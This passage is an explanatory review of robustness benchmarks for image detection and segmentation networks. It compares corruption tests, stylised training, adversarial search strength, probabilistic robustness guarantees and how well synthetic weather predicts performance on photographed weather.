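and the ratio rises with the clean score P even though nothing about the loss has changed. With L at 18, a detector with a clean AP of 36 keeps 50%, and one with a clean AP of 50 keeps 64%. That is almost the whole difference between the first and last rows. Across the Faster R-CNN backbones, Michaelis and colleagues found such a fixed penalty for every type of corruption except blur.

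Hybrid Task Cascade is still the better detector on corrupted images, by 14.5 points, but the table doesn't support the idea that its design makes corruption less harmful.

The third and fourth rows allow a fairer comparison, because their clean scores differ by only 0.1. Cascade Mask R-CNN, which has a more sophisticated head (the part that turns features into boxes), loses 20.5 points under corruption, while Faster R-CNN, which has a larger backbone, loses 17.9. The authors suggest that once corruption has spoiled the features, no head can recover the lost information. In *COCO-O*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested naturally occurring changes instead of computed ones and reached a similar conclusion, naming the backbone as the most important part for robustness. The evidence from Hybrid Task Cascade is less clear, because it combined a stronger backbone with a better head and additional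 training data.

MMDetection, a widely used detection toolbox, includes the test, which has made it easy to repeat, and one later survey covers 61 detectors. MMDetection's *Corruption Benchmarking* documentation warns that results vary slightly because the corruptions use random numbers. A difference of a tenth of a point in mPC is therefore not meaningful.

### Keeping the test corruptions out of training

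The benchmark's one rule for developers is not to train on any of the fifteen corruptions. These stand in for all the conditions that nobody has thought of, which they can do only if they are new to the network. Developers could easily raise the mPC by adding noise, fog and blur to the training images. But in 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that training image classifiers on one type of corruption did not improve their performance on the others, so a network trained on all fifteen might score very well and still fail under a different corruption.

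The four validation corruptions let developers check their progress without breaking the rule, but they closely resemble corruptions in the test set. For example, speckle noise is Gaussian noise multiplied by the pixel's brightness, so the two look nearly the same on a bright wall. A developer who tunes a network on speckle noise therefore sees in advance roughly what part of the test contains.

The rule has also become harder to check. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) presents a detector called Cauvis that uses DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network pre-trained on a very large collection of images. Such a collection surely contains fog, blur and heavily compressed files, even if nobody added them on purpose. Cauvis beat an earlier method by 13.8% in mPC on Cityscapes-C and did better under all fifteen corruptions. It beat a plain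 Faster R-CNN with DINOv2 by 6.3. The second comparison is more useful for judging the new method because both detectors had the same pre-training.

### Training on paintings

Stylising the training images stays within the rule. Image networks rely heavily on texture, which noise and blur destroy, while outlines often survive. Michaelis and colleagues therefore replaced the texture of each training photograph with that of a randomly chosen painting. A bus covered in brush strokes keeps its shape, so its labelled box still fits.

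The method, adaptive instance normalisation, works on feature maps, which record where in an image certain patterns occur. An encoder network computes these maps for the photograph and the painting. Each map of the photograph then takes on the mean and spread of the corresponding map of the painting:

z = σ(s) × (f − μ(f)) / σ(f) + μ(s)

Here f is the photograph's map, s is the painting's, μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. A decoder network turns the result z back into an image.

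The group trained Faster R-CNN on the original images, on the stylised images, and on both together. Each cell gives the clean score, then the mPC.

| Training images | PASCAL VOC | COCO | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.5 / 48.6 | 36.3 / 18.2 | 36.4 / 12.2 |
| Stylised | 68.0 / 50.0 | 21.5 / 14.1 | 28.5 / 14.7 |
| Both | 80.4 / 56.2 | 34.6 / 20.4 | 36.3 / 17.2 |

Training on both raised the mPC by 41% on Cityscapes, 16% on PASCAL VOC and 12% on COCO. The clean score barely changed except on COCO, where it dropped by 1.7 points. The same training also slightly improved results on real photographs taken in rain, in snow and at night.

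The COCO column also shows how rPC can mislead. Training on stylised images alone raised rPC from 50% to 66%, but the detector got worse on corrupted images, with mPC falling from 18.2 to 14.1. The ratio rose only because the clean score fell even more sharply.

The combined set has twice as many images, and the group seems to have left the number of passes through the data unchanged, so the networks in the bottom row trained for longer. If longer training explained the gain, the clean scores should have risen too, but they didn't. Stylising only the images used to pre-train the backbone helped much less. In a separate set of detectors, the best version of that approach raised the mPC on COCO from 15.5 to 16.2.

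Mask R-CNN, which outlines each object and draws a box around it, improved in much the same way. The mPC of its outlines on Cityscapes rose from 10.0 to 14.9. Stylisation could have prevented this gain, because it can shift the edges that such a network has to trace.

### From boxes to whole scenes

Six years later, Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation*, tried the idea on networks that label every pixel. They divided each training image into random cells and gave each cell the texture of a different painting. Texture then changes abruptly where there is no object boundary, so a network that relies on texture will make mistakes during training.

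They tested two networks on Cityscapes: DeepLabV3+, which is built from small local filters, and SegFormer, a transformer that relates distant parts of an image to each other. Their robustness score is the average mIoU on corrupted images as a percentage of the mIoU on clean images. It rose from 27.1 to 53.9 for DeepLabV3+ with sixteen cells per image, and from 32.5 to 57.8 for SegFormer with four cells.

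These figures aren't comparable with the rPC values above because Hamscher and colleagues used their own corruptions, such as contrast reduced to 1% and filters that remove all coarse or all fine detail. A few of their settings, such as a contrast factor of 1, leave the image unchanged, which raises every network's score a little. The score is also a ratio of corrupted to clean mIoU, so it can rise when clean mIoU falls, and full stylisation did lower clean mIoU somewhat. But the ratio roughly doubled, and Hamscher and colleagues describe the drop in clean mIoU as modest. Unless clean mIoU had halved, mIoU on corrupted images must have risen. When they stylised no more than half of the cells, the clean score stayed close to the original. The drop was largest for rare classes.

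The study also complicates the explanation that corruptions destroy texture but preserve shape. The authors trained further networks on images with most of the texture smoothed away. By their measure, these networks relied on shape more than any others, although the measure favours them because it uses the same kind of smoothed image. Robustness to corruptions improved only slightly for DeepLabV3+ and moderately for SegFormer. When each image was stylised with a single painting, DeepLabV3+ was hardly more robust than without stylisation, even though it relied much more on shape. Perhaps the variety of textures during training helps more than the reliance on shape.

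### Newer detectors

Detectors newer than Faster R-CNN also lose accuracy on corrupted images. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Hübner and Arens, February 2026) plots AP against corruption severity on COCO for three detectors from the fast YOLO family (YOLOv9-m, YOLOv10-m and YOLOv11-m) and one transformer, RT-DETR-l. The AP of all four fell steadily as severity rose, and the curves had similar shapes.

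The curves come from a smaller version of the test. A full run on COCO's 5,000 validation images requires 375,000 corrupted images per detector. Becker and colleagues instead assigned each image one corruption and kept it through all five severities, which requires 25,000. Each corruption then affects only a few hundred images, and a single AP covers the whole mixture. This differs from an average of separate APs, so a point on these curves is not an mPC.

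The study also counted every box with a confidence above 0.001. This is sensible for computing AP, which needs the whole range of confidences, but a deployed system would discard most of those boxes and could miss more objects than the curves suggest. The study is about a monitor that warns of degraded images, because a detector that finds nothing in a ruined image gives the same output as it would for an empty road.

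YOLOv10-m was tested on both the standard corruptions and 24 distortions from research on how people judge image quality. The standard corruptions generally reduced its performance more, so testing with the 24 distortions alone would have made the detector look more robust.

### What the average hides

Cityscapes-C became a regular test for new training methods. Studies that use it often adopt the term "domain generalisation" and treat each corruption as a new domain, though they measure robustness, since the streets and cameras are the same. *Object-Aware Domain Generalization for Object Detection* (2023) introduced OA-Mix, which takes account of object locations when altering training images, and OA-DG, which adds a training objective. *Object Style Diffusion for Generalized Object Detection in Urban Scene* (2024) reports the scores of both by corruption group.

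| AP on | Stylised | OA-Mix | OA-DG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 36.3 | 42.7 | 43.4 |
| Noise | 5.3 | 8.2 | 9.1 |
| Blur | 14.9 | 17.2 | 18.1 |
| Weather | 20.7 | 26.2 | 27.3 |
| Digital | 25.0 | 28.6 | 29.7 |
| All fifteen (mPC) | 17.2 | 20.8 | 21.8 |

All three detectors are close to useless under noise, although an mPC of around 20 does not show this. Averages for each group of corruptions also hide large differences. *PhysAug* (2024) lists OA-Mix's score for each corruption, and the scores range from 5.2 (12% of its clean score) to 40.2 (94%). The weather group averages 26.2, but its scores range from 5.2 to 38.7.

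OA-Mix's advantage over stylised training may also be smaller than the table suggests. The stylised column has the same clean AP and mPC that Michaelis and colleagues reported for training on both kinds of image, so it is probably their 2019 result. OA-Mix's clean AP is 6.4 points higher. As a share of clean AP, mPC is similar for the two, at 47% for stylised training and 49% for OA-Mix, so some of the gain in mPC may come from a better-trained detector.

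Averaging over severities hides differences in the same way. Suppose one detector scores 36, 33, 20, 8 and 3 at the five severities of fog, and another scores 26, 23, 20, 17 and 14. Both average 20, but the first is much better in light fog and detects almost nothing in dense fog, so a driver who sometimes meets dense fog should prefer the second. The average also gives every severity the same weight, although vehicles meet light fog far more often than dense fog. Severity levels may not be comparable across corruptions either, since severity 3 of one may do much more harm than severity 3 of another.

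Weighting the fifteen corruptions equally is just as arbitrary. Noise counts for three fifteenths of the mPC and each of the other groups for four, only because the list contains three types of noise and four of each other kind of corruption. Noise matters far more than that for a camera with a cheap sensor that is used mostly at night. A buyer of such a camera can get the relevant figures fairly easily, because MMDetection can run any combination of corruptions and severities.

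## What 137 networks show under corruptions and worst-case search

Corruption tests for segmentation networks and for detectors appeared in the same year. Kamann and Rother (2019), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, scored networks on almost 400,000 corrupted images from Cityscapes, PASCAL VOC and ADE20K, a collection of varied scenes with 150 classes. They took 16 corruptions from earlier work and added three that imitate a camera more closely: noise that is strongest in dark areas, blur that grows towards the edge of the picture, and the barrel distortion of a lens. Barrel distortion moves objects, so they distorted the ground truth in the same way.

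Most of the work went into one network, DeepLabv3+. Kamann and Rother exchanged its backbone, then removed or replaced its other parts one at a time, retraining after each change, for a total of more than 100 training runs. Because only one part changed at a time, they could trace a difference in robustness to that part, which can't be done when comparing finished networks that differ in several ways.

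DeepLabv3+ networks with better backbones generally lost fewer points under corruption. On Cityscapes, the version with the smallest backbone scored 72.0 on clean images and lost an average of 36.6 points over the 19 corruptions, while the version with the best backbone scored 78.6 and lost 31.8. Among six networks of other designs, those with higher clean scores tended to lose slightly more.

The Dense Prediction Cell, a component that an automated search designed to maximise accuracy on clean images, made the network less robust to noise. It raised the clean score from 78.6 to 78.8, so a developer who tested only on clean images would have chosen it. But it lowered the score from 14.9 to 7.3 under Gaussian noise and from 10.8 to 2.8 under impulse noise.

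Corruptions that destroy texture, such as noise, snow, frost and JPEG compression, did more harm than blur or changes in brightness. The realistic lens blur lowered most networks' scores by only about 2 points.

### A much larger test

In May 2025, researchers at the University of Mannheim and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics published *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, benchmarks for segmentation and detection. The benchmarks cover 76 segmentation models on four image collections and 61 detectors on two, with 6,139 evaluations in total. The software stores the results, so others can look them up without running the networks again.

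Many of the 137 networks have similar designs. The 76 segmentation models combine seven architectures with various backbones and training sets, so a trend across them is weaker evidence than 76 independent designs would give. The detectors are more varied, with more than 30 architectures, but nearly all of their results come from COCO.

In the 2025 benchmark, clean and corrupted scores were again linked, though more loosely than Kamann and Rother had found, and the backbone was again important. Results also depended on the dataset. Networks that did well on clean ADE20K images also did well on clean Cityscapes images, but their lowest scores under corruption correlated only weakly between the two datasets. Kamann and Rother had similarly found that filters with gaps between their points, which take in a wider area, helped against blur on Cityscapes but not on PASCAL VOC. The 2025 benchmark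 did not repeat the experiment with the Dense Prediction Cell, so the warning about it still rests on the 2019 results.

It is less clear which corruptions do the most harm. In *Robustness Analysis on Foundational Segmentation Models*, Schiappa, Azad and colleagues (2023) applied 17 perturbations at five severities to newer and mostly larger networks. Blur and compression harmed these networks most, while noise did comparatively little harm. The networks may have improved, but the studies also used different severity settings, and changing those settings could reverse the order.

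### The lowest score instead of the average

The 2025 benchmark summarises each network by its lowest scores. The measure for corruptions is

G(s) = min_c P(c, s)

where P(c, s) is the mIoU or AP under corruption c at severity s. The published results use severity 3. For segmentation, c runs over the fifteen standard corruptions. The paper calls G a measure of generalisation ability, but it measures robustness.

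The other measure, R, is the network's score on images perturbed by a program that searches for the most damaging change within a fixed limit. In the main setting, no pixel value may change by more than 8 on the scale from 0 to 255 (written as 8/255), and the search runs for 20 steps. The benchmark runs three search methods against segmentation models and two against detectors.

Two networks can rank in one order by average score and in the opposite order by minimum score. Kamann and Rother's 2019 Cityscapes results contain several such pairs. Their published scores are averages over severities, so the last two columns here illustrate this reversal but are not values of G.

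| Network | Clean mIoU | Mean over 19 corruptions | Lowest score | Corruption responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSCNN | 80.9 | 41.7 | 2.6 | Impulse noise |
| DeepLabv3+ (Xception-71) | 78.6 | 46.8 | 10.8 | Impulse noise |
| DeepLabv3+ (Xception-41) | 77.8 | 46.0 | 17.0 | Gaussian noise |
| ResNet-38 | 77.5 | 38.8 | 13.5 | Snow |

GSCNN scores higher than ResNet-38 on clean images and on average, but it recognises almost nothing under impulse noise. The two versions of DeepLabv3+ have nearly the same average score, but the smaller version's lowest score is clearly higher.

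The noise scores cover only severities 1 to 3, while the others cover all five, so comparing the noise scores with the snow scores is a little unfair. The missing severities don't change the order of GSCNN and ResNet-38. Even if ResNet-38 scored zero at the two missing severities, its average under Gaussian noise would be three fifths of 13.7, or 8.2. That is still three times GSCNN's score under impulse noise, which including the two higher severities could hardly raise.

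The minimum is the better guide for a machine that has to keep working in every listed condition. But adding a corruption to the list can lower the minimum but never raise it, so one unlucky choice of corruption can decide the whole result.

The detectors were tested on the fifteen standard corruptions and eight more that use estimated depth, such as fog that thickens with distance and blur from a moving camera. They kept reasonable scores under most corruptions but failed almost completely under the depth-based fog and two kinds of motion blur. As a result, G is very low for every detector and hardly separates them. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* argues for keeping these corruptions because they are realistic. That is fair for fog, but the blur from a camera moving forwards probably smears objects past the edges of their labelled boxes, as zoom blur does, so part of the failure may come from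 the labels.

A detector's average over the depth-based corruptions closely tracked its average over the standard ones. A developer who only wants to compare detectors can therefore skip the depth-based set, which takes much more computing time than the standard set.

### How far the clean score predicts the rest

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* reports a strong correlation between the clean score and G for detectors. For segmentation models, it reports "some correlation" in the main text but a strong one in the summary table. InternImage, a recent family of backbones, had good clean scores and the best scores under corruption. DeepLabV3, the predecessor of DeepLabv3+, did poorly under corruption.

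This kind of correlation is useful for choosing a network, but it doesn't show that networks with high clean scores lose fewer points on corrupted images. If every network lost exactly 18 points, the correlation between clean and corrupted scores would be perfect. Even InternImage fell far below its clean score.

There are also clear exceptions. With a ResNet-50 backbone, the detectors DDQ-DETR and DINO scored decently on clean images but very poorly on corrupted ones. With Swin-L, a large backbone of a newer type, both were among the more robust detectors tested. The number of parameters alone was a weaker guide, correlating only moderately with the scores under corruption.

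### Are transformers more robust?

Swin-L is a transformer, like SegFormer, whereas ResNet-50 is a convolutional network (CNN), built from small local filters. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* concludes that transformer backbones are clearly better under corruption in both tasks, and comparisons between networks with the same head but different backbones support this. But most of the CNNs compared are ResNets and their close relatives, which date from 2015 to 2017.

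Among detectors, the newer CNN backbone ConvNeXt-B (2022) came close to the transformers in robustness. The most robust segmentation backbone in the benchmark, InternImage, is also a CNN, as Schiappa and colleagues describe it, although the paper lists it with the transformers.

Schiappa and colleagues give figures for the same contrast, as the percentage of its clean score that each network kept, averaged over all 17 perturbations and five severities.

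| Network | Type of backbone | COCO, outlines of single objects | ADE20K, every pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Former (ResNet-50) | Older CNN | 68% | 65% |
| Mask2Former (Swin-L) | Transformer | 81% | 87% |
| InternImage | Newer CNN | 81% | 87% |

Mask2Former gains a lot when its backbone changes from ResNet-50 to Swin-L, a transformer, but a large modern CNN does just as well. The change also increases Mask2Former from 44 million to 216 million parameters, so size could explain some of the gain. These results support replacing an old ResNet, but they don't show that the replacement has to be a transformer, or that the gain comes from the way transformers relate distant parts of the image.

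### Near-total failure under optimised perturbations

At the 8/255 limit, the strongest of the three searches reduced the mIoU of almost every segmentation model in the 2025 benchmark to about zero. Nobody can tell from scores that low whether a better clean score helps, and *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* calls the limit "simply too strong" for studying correlations.

The researchers also tried limiting the total change to 64, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes over all pixel values. Under this limit, models with higher clean scores did keep higher scores, and large versions of SegFormer and InternImage showed some robustness.

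The models look more robust in that result mainly because the permitted perturbation is much smaller. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values. If each changes by 8, the L2 norm of the change is 8 × √786,432, or about 7,100. If the limit of 64 uses the same scale from 0 to 255, it is less than a hundredth of that.

Mask2Former kept slightly more of its score than the other networks at 8/255, but it faced an easier test because two of the three searches do not work on its design. In a longer search with the much tighter limit of 2/255, its mIoU fell to 0.35%, while a small SegFormer kept 3.8%. According to the appendix, Mask2Former is "merely harder to attack". This weakens the main text's use of the network as evidence that a smaller model can be more robust than a larger one.

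Some detectors with large backbones kept more of their score at 8/255, but across all detectors the clean score predicted robustness only weakly at best. Both searches used against detectors were general-purpose. The paper acknowledges that specialised searches might find further weaknesses, so the detectors' R scores are probably too high.

The two kinds of perturbation can also cause different errors. In one example from the benchmark, zoom blur and fog made a detector miss most of the objects, while an optimised perturbation made it report objects that weren't there.

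### Why a corruption test gives no bound

Suppose W is the lowest score that any perturbation within a certain limit could cause. A test tries some of those perturbations and reports the lowest score it finds, F. Then

F ≥ W

because the test may have missed the worst one. A low F proves that a network is fragile. A high F leaves open how low W is.

A corruption test covers almost none of the possible perturbations. With a limit of 8, each pixel value can change by any whole number from −8 to +8, which gives 17 options. A 512 by 512 colour image has 786,432 pixel values, so there are 17^786,432 possible perturbations. The benchmark applies fifteen corruptions, and several lie far outside the limit. Gaussian noise at severity 3, for example, has a standard deviation of 46, so it changes most pixel values by much more than 8.

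Random perturbations also poorly represent the harmful ones, because the effects of their individual pixel changes largely cancel out. In a simplified example, 10,000 pixel values influence the network's decision at one pixel, and raising or lowering any of them by 1 shifts the margin between the two leading classes by 0.01. If each value changes by 8 in a random direction, the typical total shift is 0.01 × 8 × √10,000 = 8. If every change pushes the margin the same way, the total is 0.01 × 8 × 10,000 = 800. A margin of 100 would easily withstand the random change but not the coordinated one. Effects don't add up this neatly in real networks, but the example shows how a network can tolerate strong noise and still fail under a change too small to see.

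The benchmark's own results support this. For detectors, the researchers found no correlation between G and R, though the low G scores make that hard to judge. For segmentation models, they found a modest positive correlation, but only under the limit on total change. Improving one measure may therefore leave the other unchanged.

### Weak searches make networks look robust

The inequality also applies to optimised perturbations. A search that stops early or covers the wrong region gives a score above W, which makes the network look better than it is.

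In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Levente Halmosi and two colleagues tested 22 networks trained to resist such perturbations. On each image, they ran ten different searches at the usual limit and kept the most damaging result. The table gives their results for three versions of DeepLabv3 on Cityscapes, scored by mIoU averaged image by image.

| | Ordinary training | Half the training images perturbed (DDC-AT) | All training images perturbed (SegPGD-AT-100) |
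|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 51.2 | 49.6 | 32.7 |
| Weakest search | 5.5 | 45.3 | 32.8 |
| Strongest single search | 0.0 | 0.6 | 23.1 |
| All ten combined | 0.0 | 0.02 | 21.8 |

The DDC-AT network keeps almost none of its clean score in the worst case, but an evaluator who used only the weakest search would have reported that it keeps 91%. Changing one setting in that search was enough to lower the score from 45.3 to 20.8.

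This affects published figures. For example, the appendix to *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* lists an mIoU of 23.0 for a DDC-AT network after a ten-step search, but in tests by Halmosi and colleagues, every DDC-AT network ended at 0.04 or less on every measure they used. The test procedures differed somewhat, but that can't plausibly explain such a large gap.

Networks trained only on perturbed images resisted to some extent, but their clean scores fell sharply, by more than a third for the one in the table. Another group kept clean scores close to normal and still seemed robust, with an mIoU of 32.8 for the smaller version under all ten searches. That figure pools the pixels of all images, which hides the loss of small objects that the searches removed from the prediction, and the score was only 13.2 when averaged image by image.

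No search was strongest against every network. The combined score of 21.8 is only an upper bound on the true worst-case score, and adding an eleventh search might lower it.

### What a probabilistic guarantee covers

Some methods can prove that no perturbation within a limit changes a network's answer. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) reports that these methods don't scale to segmentation networks and offers a weaker but workable guarantee.

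The user picks one image and one set of permitted perturbations, for example every change to the whole image up to a certain total size. A program draws 8,000 perturbed versions at random and runs the network on each. It then computes an interval for every class at every pixel from the outputs and some further draws used to prepare the calculation. If the interval of the originally predicted class lies entirely above all the others, the pixel counts as robust. If another class's interval lies entirely above the rest, the pixel counts as non-robust. If the top intervals overlap, the pixel's status is unknown.

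The intervals are just wide enough that one of the 8,000 draws falls outside. Suppose that more than 0.1% of all possible draws would fall outside as well. Then 8,000 draws should contain at least eight such cases on average, and the chance of getting no more than one is at most

0.999^8000 + 8000 × 0.001 × 0.999^7999 ≈ 0.003

The guarantee is that, with 99.7% confidence, at least 99.9% of the perturbations drawn at random from the chosen set leave the labels of all robust pixels unchanged at the same time.

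The guarantee applies only to that image and that set of perturbations. The program has to run again for each new image, which took between 6 and 18 minutes on average for the three main networks. The guarantee also assumes that perturbations follow the same random distribution the program drew from, with every permitted one equally likely, which isn't true of fog, dirt or a failing sensor.

The guarantee may not cover an optimised perturbation, even when every pixel in the image counts as robust. One in a thousand random draws may still change a label, and a worst-case search looks for those rare cases. Hashemi and colleagues assume a uniform distribution and leave an extension to worst-case distributions for future work.

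A robust pixel isn't necessarily labelled correctly. If the network labels pavement as road in the clean image and still does so when the image is perturbed, those pixels count as robust. The reported percentage of robust pixels therefore measures stability and can't replace mIoU.

An older approach, randomised smoothing, covers every perturbation up to a given total size, again with a stated confidence. But its guarantee applies to a modified network that labels each pixel by a vote over many noisy copies of the image. Smoothing also leaves many pixels undecided. On Cityscapes, at the largest perturbation size compared, two smoothing methods left 39% and 28% of pixels without a guarantee. The method of Hashemi and colleagues left 0.08% in a version that used 921 draws, with a guarantee of 99% coverage, though much of that advantage comes from the guarantee being weaker.

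That comparison allowed only tiny changes, with a total of at most 0.82. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual in such work, and the change spreads evenly over the 6.3 million values of a Cityscapes image, each value shifts by less than a tenth of a grey level.

### Promptable models

The networks in the 2025 benchmark mostly recognise a fixed list of classes. Promptable models, of which the Segment Anything Model (SAM) family is the best known, instead segment whatever the user points to, boxes in or names. Developers train these models on enormous image collections, so one might expect them to cope well with damaged images.

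Systems built on SAM showed no special advantage in early tests. Schiappa and colleagues tested two in which a separate detector draws boxes and SAM outlines the objects inside. On COCO, the two systems kept 81% and 80% of their clean scores, about the same as Mask2Former with the Swin-L backbone. Only one was tested on ADE20K, which it had not been trained on, and it kept 73% of its clean score, compared with 92% for Mask2Former.

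ODISE, another model that accepts class names as text, outlined a person correctly under the mildest JPEG compression but also labelled the person as a handbag. The outline deteriorated only at higher severities. Models that take text prompts match regions to words in a separate step, which can fail at a lower severity than outlining does.

SAM 3, a later version, accepts text prompts directly. *ROSE-SAM3* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests it under corruption on eight collections of satellite, aerial and drone images. The method leaves SAM 3 unchanged and uses clean, unlabelled images from the same collection to choose better descriptions for each class, such as different ways of describing a roof. The test then applies six corruptions at one fixed strength each: Gaussian noise, motion blur, reduced resolution, fog, shadow and stripes.

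| Method | Built on | Clean mIoU | Mean over six corruptions | Lowest score (Gaussian noise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSE-SAM3 | SAM 3 | 57.3 | 54.7 | 52.4 |
| SegEarth-OV3 | SAM 3 | 53.8 | 51.8 | 48.4 |
| ActiveSAM | SAM 3 | 47.9 | 50.0 | 48.1 |
| RSCLIP | CLIP | 40.0 | 35.7 | 34.0 |
| CorrCLIP | CLIP | 40.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 |

CLIP is an older model that matches images with text. ROSE-SAM3 has the highest score in every column, so it ranks first on both the mean and the minimum. It keeps 95% of its clean score, and the detectors in the 2019 test kept 31% to 65%. Its test was much easier, with six corruptions at one fixed strength instead of fifteen at severities up to 5, so these figures don't show that it is more robust. SegEarth-OV3 keeps 96%, so the choice of descriptions raised the score on both clean and corrupted images but did little to reduce the share lost to corruption.

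A loss means little unless the clean and corrupted scores come from the same run, and in two rows they probably don't. ActiveSAM scores higher on corrupted images than on clean ones, which suggests that its two scores come from different set-ups. CorrCLIP appears to lose 17 points, but it scores between 22 and 25 under every corruption, however mild. Its clean score of 40.7 comes from another team's publication, while Song and colleagues ran the corrupted images themselves. CorrCLIP most likely scored far below 40.7 in their set-up even before any corruption.

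The test simulates fog with a uniform light-grey layer. This would be crude for a street scene, but it is much more realistic for images taken straight down from a satellite or an aircraft, because every point on the ground is at nearly the same distance from the camera. It is less realistic for drone images taken at an angle, where the far edge of the picture should be haziest.

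## Synthetic weather against photographed weather

People test networks on synthetic fog to predict how the networks will cope with real fog. Researchers can check those predictions by scoring the same networks on both. The main study of this kind, published in 2025, found strong agreement on average but weak agreement for fog and for night. The study concludes that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real weather, which is a stronger claim than its results justify.

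### Two tests from 2019

Networks that do well on Cityscapes can do badly on other road photographs. In *Performance Assessment of Convolutional Neural Networks for Semantic Image Segmentation*, Leipnitz, Strutz and Jokisch investigated whether the cause was the unfamiliar scenes or the different brightness, contrast and colour of another camera's images. They kept the Cityscapes scenes and changed only the image properties. They tested eight networks, shifting every pixel value up or down by as much as 50, multiplying the values by 0.5 to 2, and raising or lowering the colour saturation.

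Darkening the images greatly lowered the scores of all eight networks, while brightening them had little effect on any network except ICNet. Cityscapes images are already dark, with average colour values between 72 and 83 out of 255. Subtracting 50 turns every value of 50 or less into 0, so neighbouring pixels of 40 and 20 both become black and the edge between them disappears. Adding 50 instead makes them 90 and 70, which preserves the edge. Raising or lowering the saturation also reduced the scores steeply.

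Image properties alone can therefore reduce performance a lot, but the study doesn't show how much of the loss on other photographs they explain. Leipnitz and his co-authors had only four such photographs, without labels, and judged the results by eye. The four also differed from Cityscapes in scene and camera. DeepLabv3+ produced the best-looking results on them and had also handled the altered Cityscapes images best, which is a first hint that rankings on altered images might carry over to other photographs.

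Michaelis and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, trained on original images, stylised images or both, on two further labelled collections. Foggy Cityscapes adds synthetic fog to Cityscapes images using the haze equation. BDD100K contains 100,000 real driving videos labelled with weather and time of day. The table gives the average precision (AP).

| Training images | Fifteen corruptions, Cityscapes | Densest computed fog, Cityscapes | Photographed snow, BDD100K | Photographed night, BDD100K |
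|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.2 | 18.7 | 23.6 | 21.5 |
| Stylised | 14.7 | 22.5 | 18.7 | 16.8 |
| Both | 17.2 | 26.2 | 24.2 | 22.5 |

Michaelis and colleagues count Foggy Cityscapes among the "natural" distortions, but its fog is simulated, so the first two columns only show agreement between two simulations. Adding stylised images to the training set raised scores by 5.0 and 7.5 points in the synthetic columns, but by only 0.6 on photographs of snow and 1.0 on photographs taken at night. Training on stylised images alone raised scores in both synthetic columns and lowered them by nearly 5 points in both photographed ones.

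The comparison is rough because the detectors in the last two columns were trained on BDD100K and those in the first two on Cityscapes. The real weather was also often mild. Many images labelled as rainy showed only wet roads, and the ordinary detector lost just 0.2 points on them. BDD100K's validation set had only 13 foggy images, too few for a meaningful score. Three versions of one detector are also not enough to establish a correlation.

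### Photographs of harsh weather

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) supplied photographs of harsher conditions in *ACDC*. They drove around Switzerland with a GoPro camera and recorded in fog, at night, in rain or in snow, but never in two of these at once. They selected 4,006 images, about a thousand per condition, from the stretches where the condition was intense. ACDC uses the same 19 classes as the usual Cityscapes test, so a network trained on Cityscapes can run on it unchanged.

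Labelling one image took 3.3 hours on average. Annotators first marked what they could recognise with certainty in the bad-weather image. They then used the video and a photograph of the same place in clear weather to fill in regions such as the edge of a road under snow. A network therefore loses points for misclassifying pixels that nobody could identify from the image alone. This also happens in a synthetic test that keeps the original image's labels, so the two kinds of score are comparable in this respect.

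Networks trained on Cityscapes did badly on ACDC. For RefineNet and DeepLabv3+, the table gives the official Cityscapes scores listed by Leipnitz and his co-authors, and the versions tested on ACDC may differ slightly.

| Network (mIoU) | Cityscapes | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All of ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | 73.6 | 46.4 | 29.0 | 52.6 | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| DeepLabv3+ | 82.1 | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 41.6 |
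| HRNet | 80.4 | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 35.3 |

RefineNet has the lowest score on Cityscapes and the highest in every kind of bad weather. HRNet loses more than half its score, but it reached 75.0 after training on ACDC's own images, so most of that loss doesn't come from information missing in the photographs. Night is still the hardest condition for newer networks. *LiDSeg* (2026) reports 75.1 for a network that also trained on ACDC labels and scored lowest at night.

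The places and the camera also differ between Cityscapes and ACDC, so a score on ACDC reflects more than the weather.

### The correlations

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) scored the same networks on ACDC and on Cityscapes images with the fifteen standard corruptions applied. They list 26 combinations of architecture and backbone trained on Cityscapes, from the 2015 UNet to several sizes of SegFormer and InternImage. They set every corruption to severity 3 because they considered severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong.

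They compared the two sets of scores by Pearson correlation:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x is a network's mIoU on the synthetic images, y is its mIoU on the photographs, x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all networks, and the sums run over the networks. The correlation r is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relation.

The square of r is the share of the variance in one score that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for. The last column of the table converts r into a figure a buyer can use, the chance that two networks picked at random rank in the same order in both tests. This chance equals 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π if the scores follow a joint normal distribution, which is only an approximation here. Guessing the order would be right 50% of the time.

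| Synthetic test | Photographs | r | Variance accounted for | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of fifteen corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 58% | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% | 59% |

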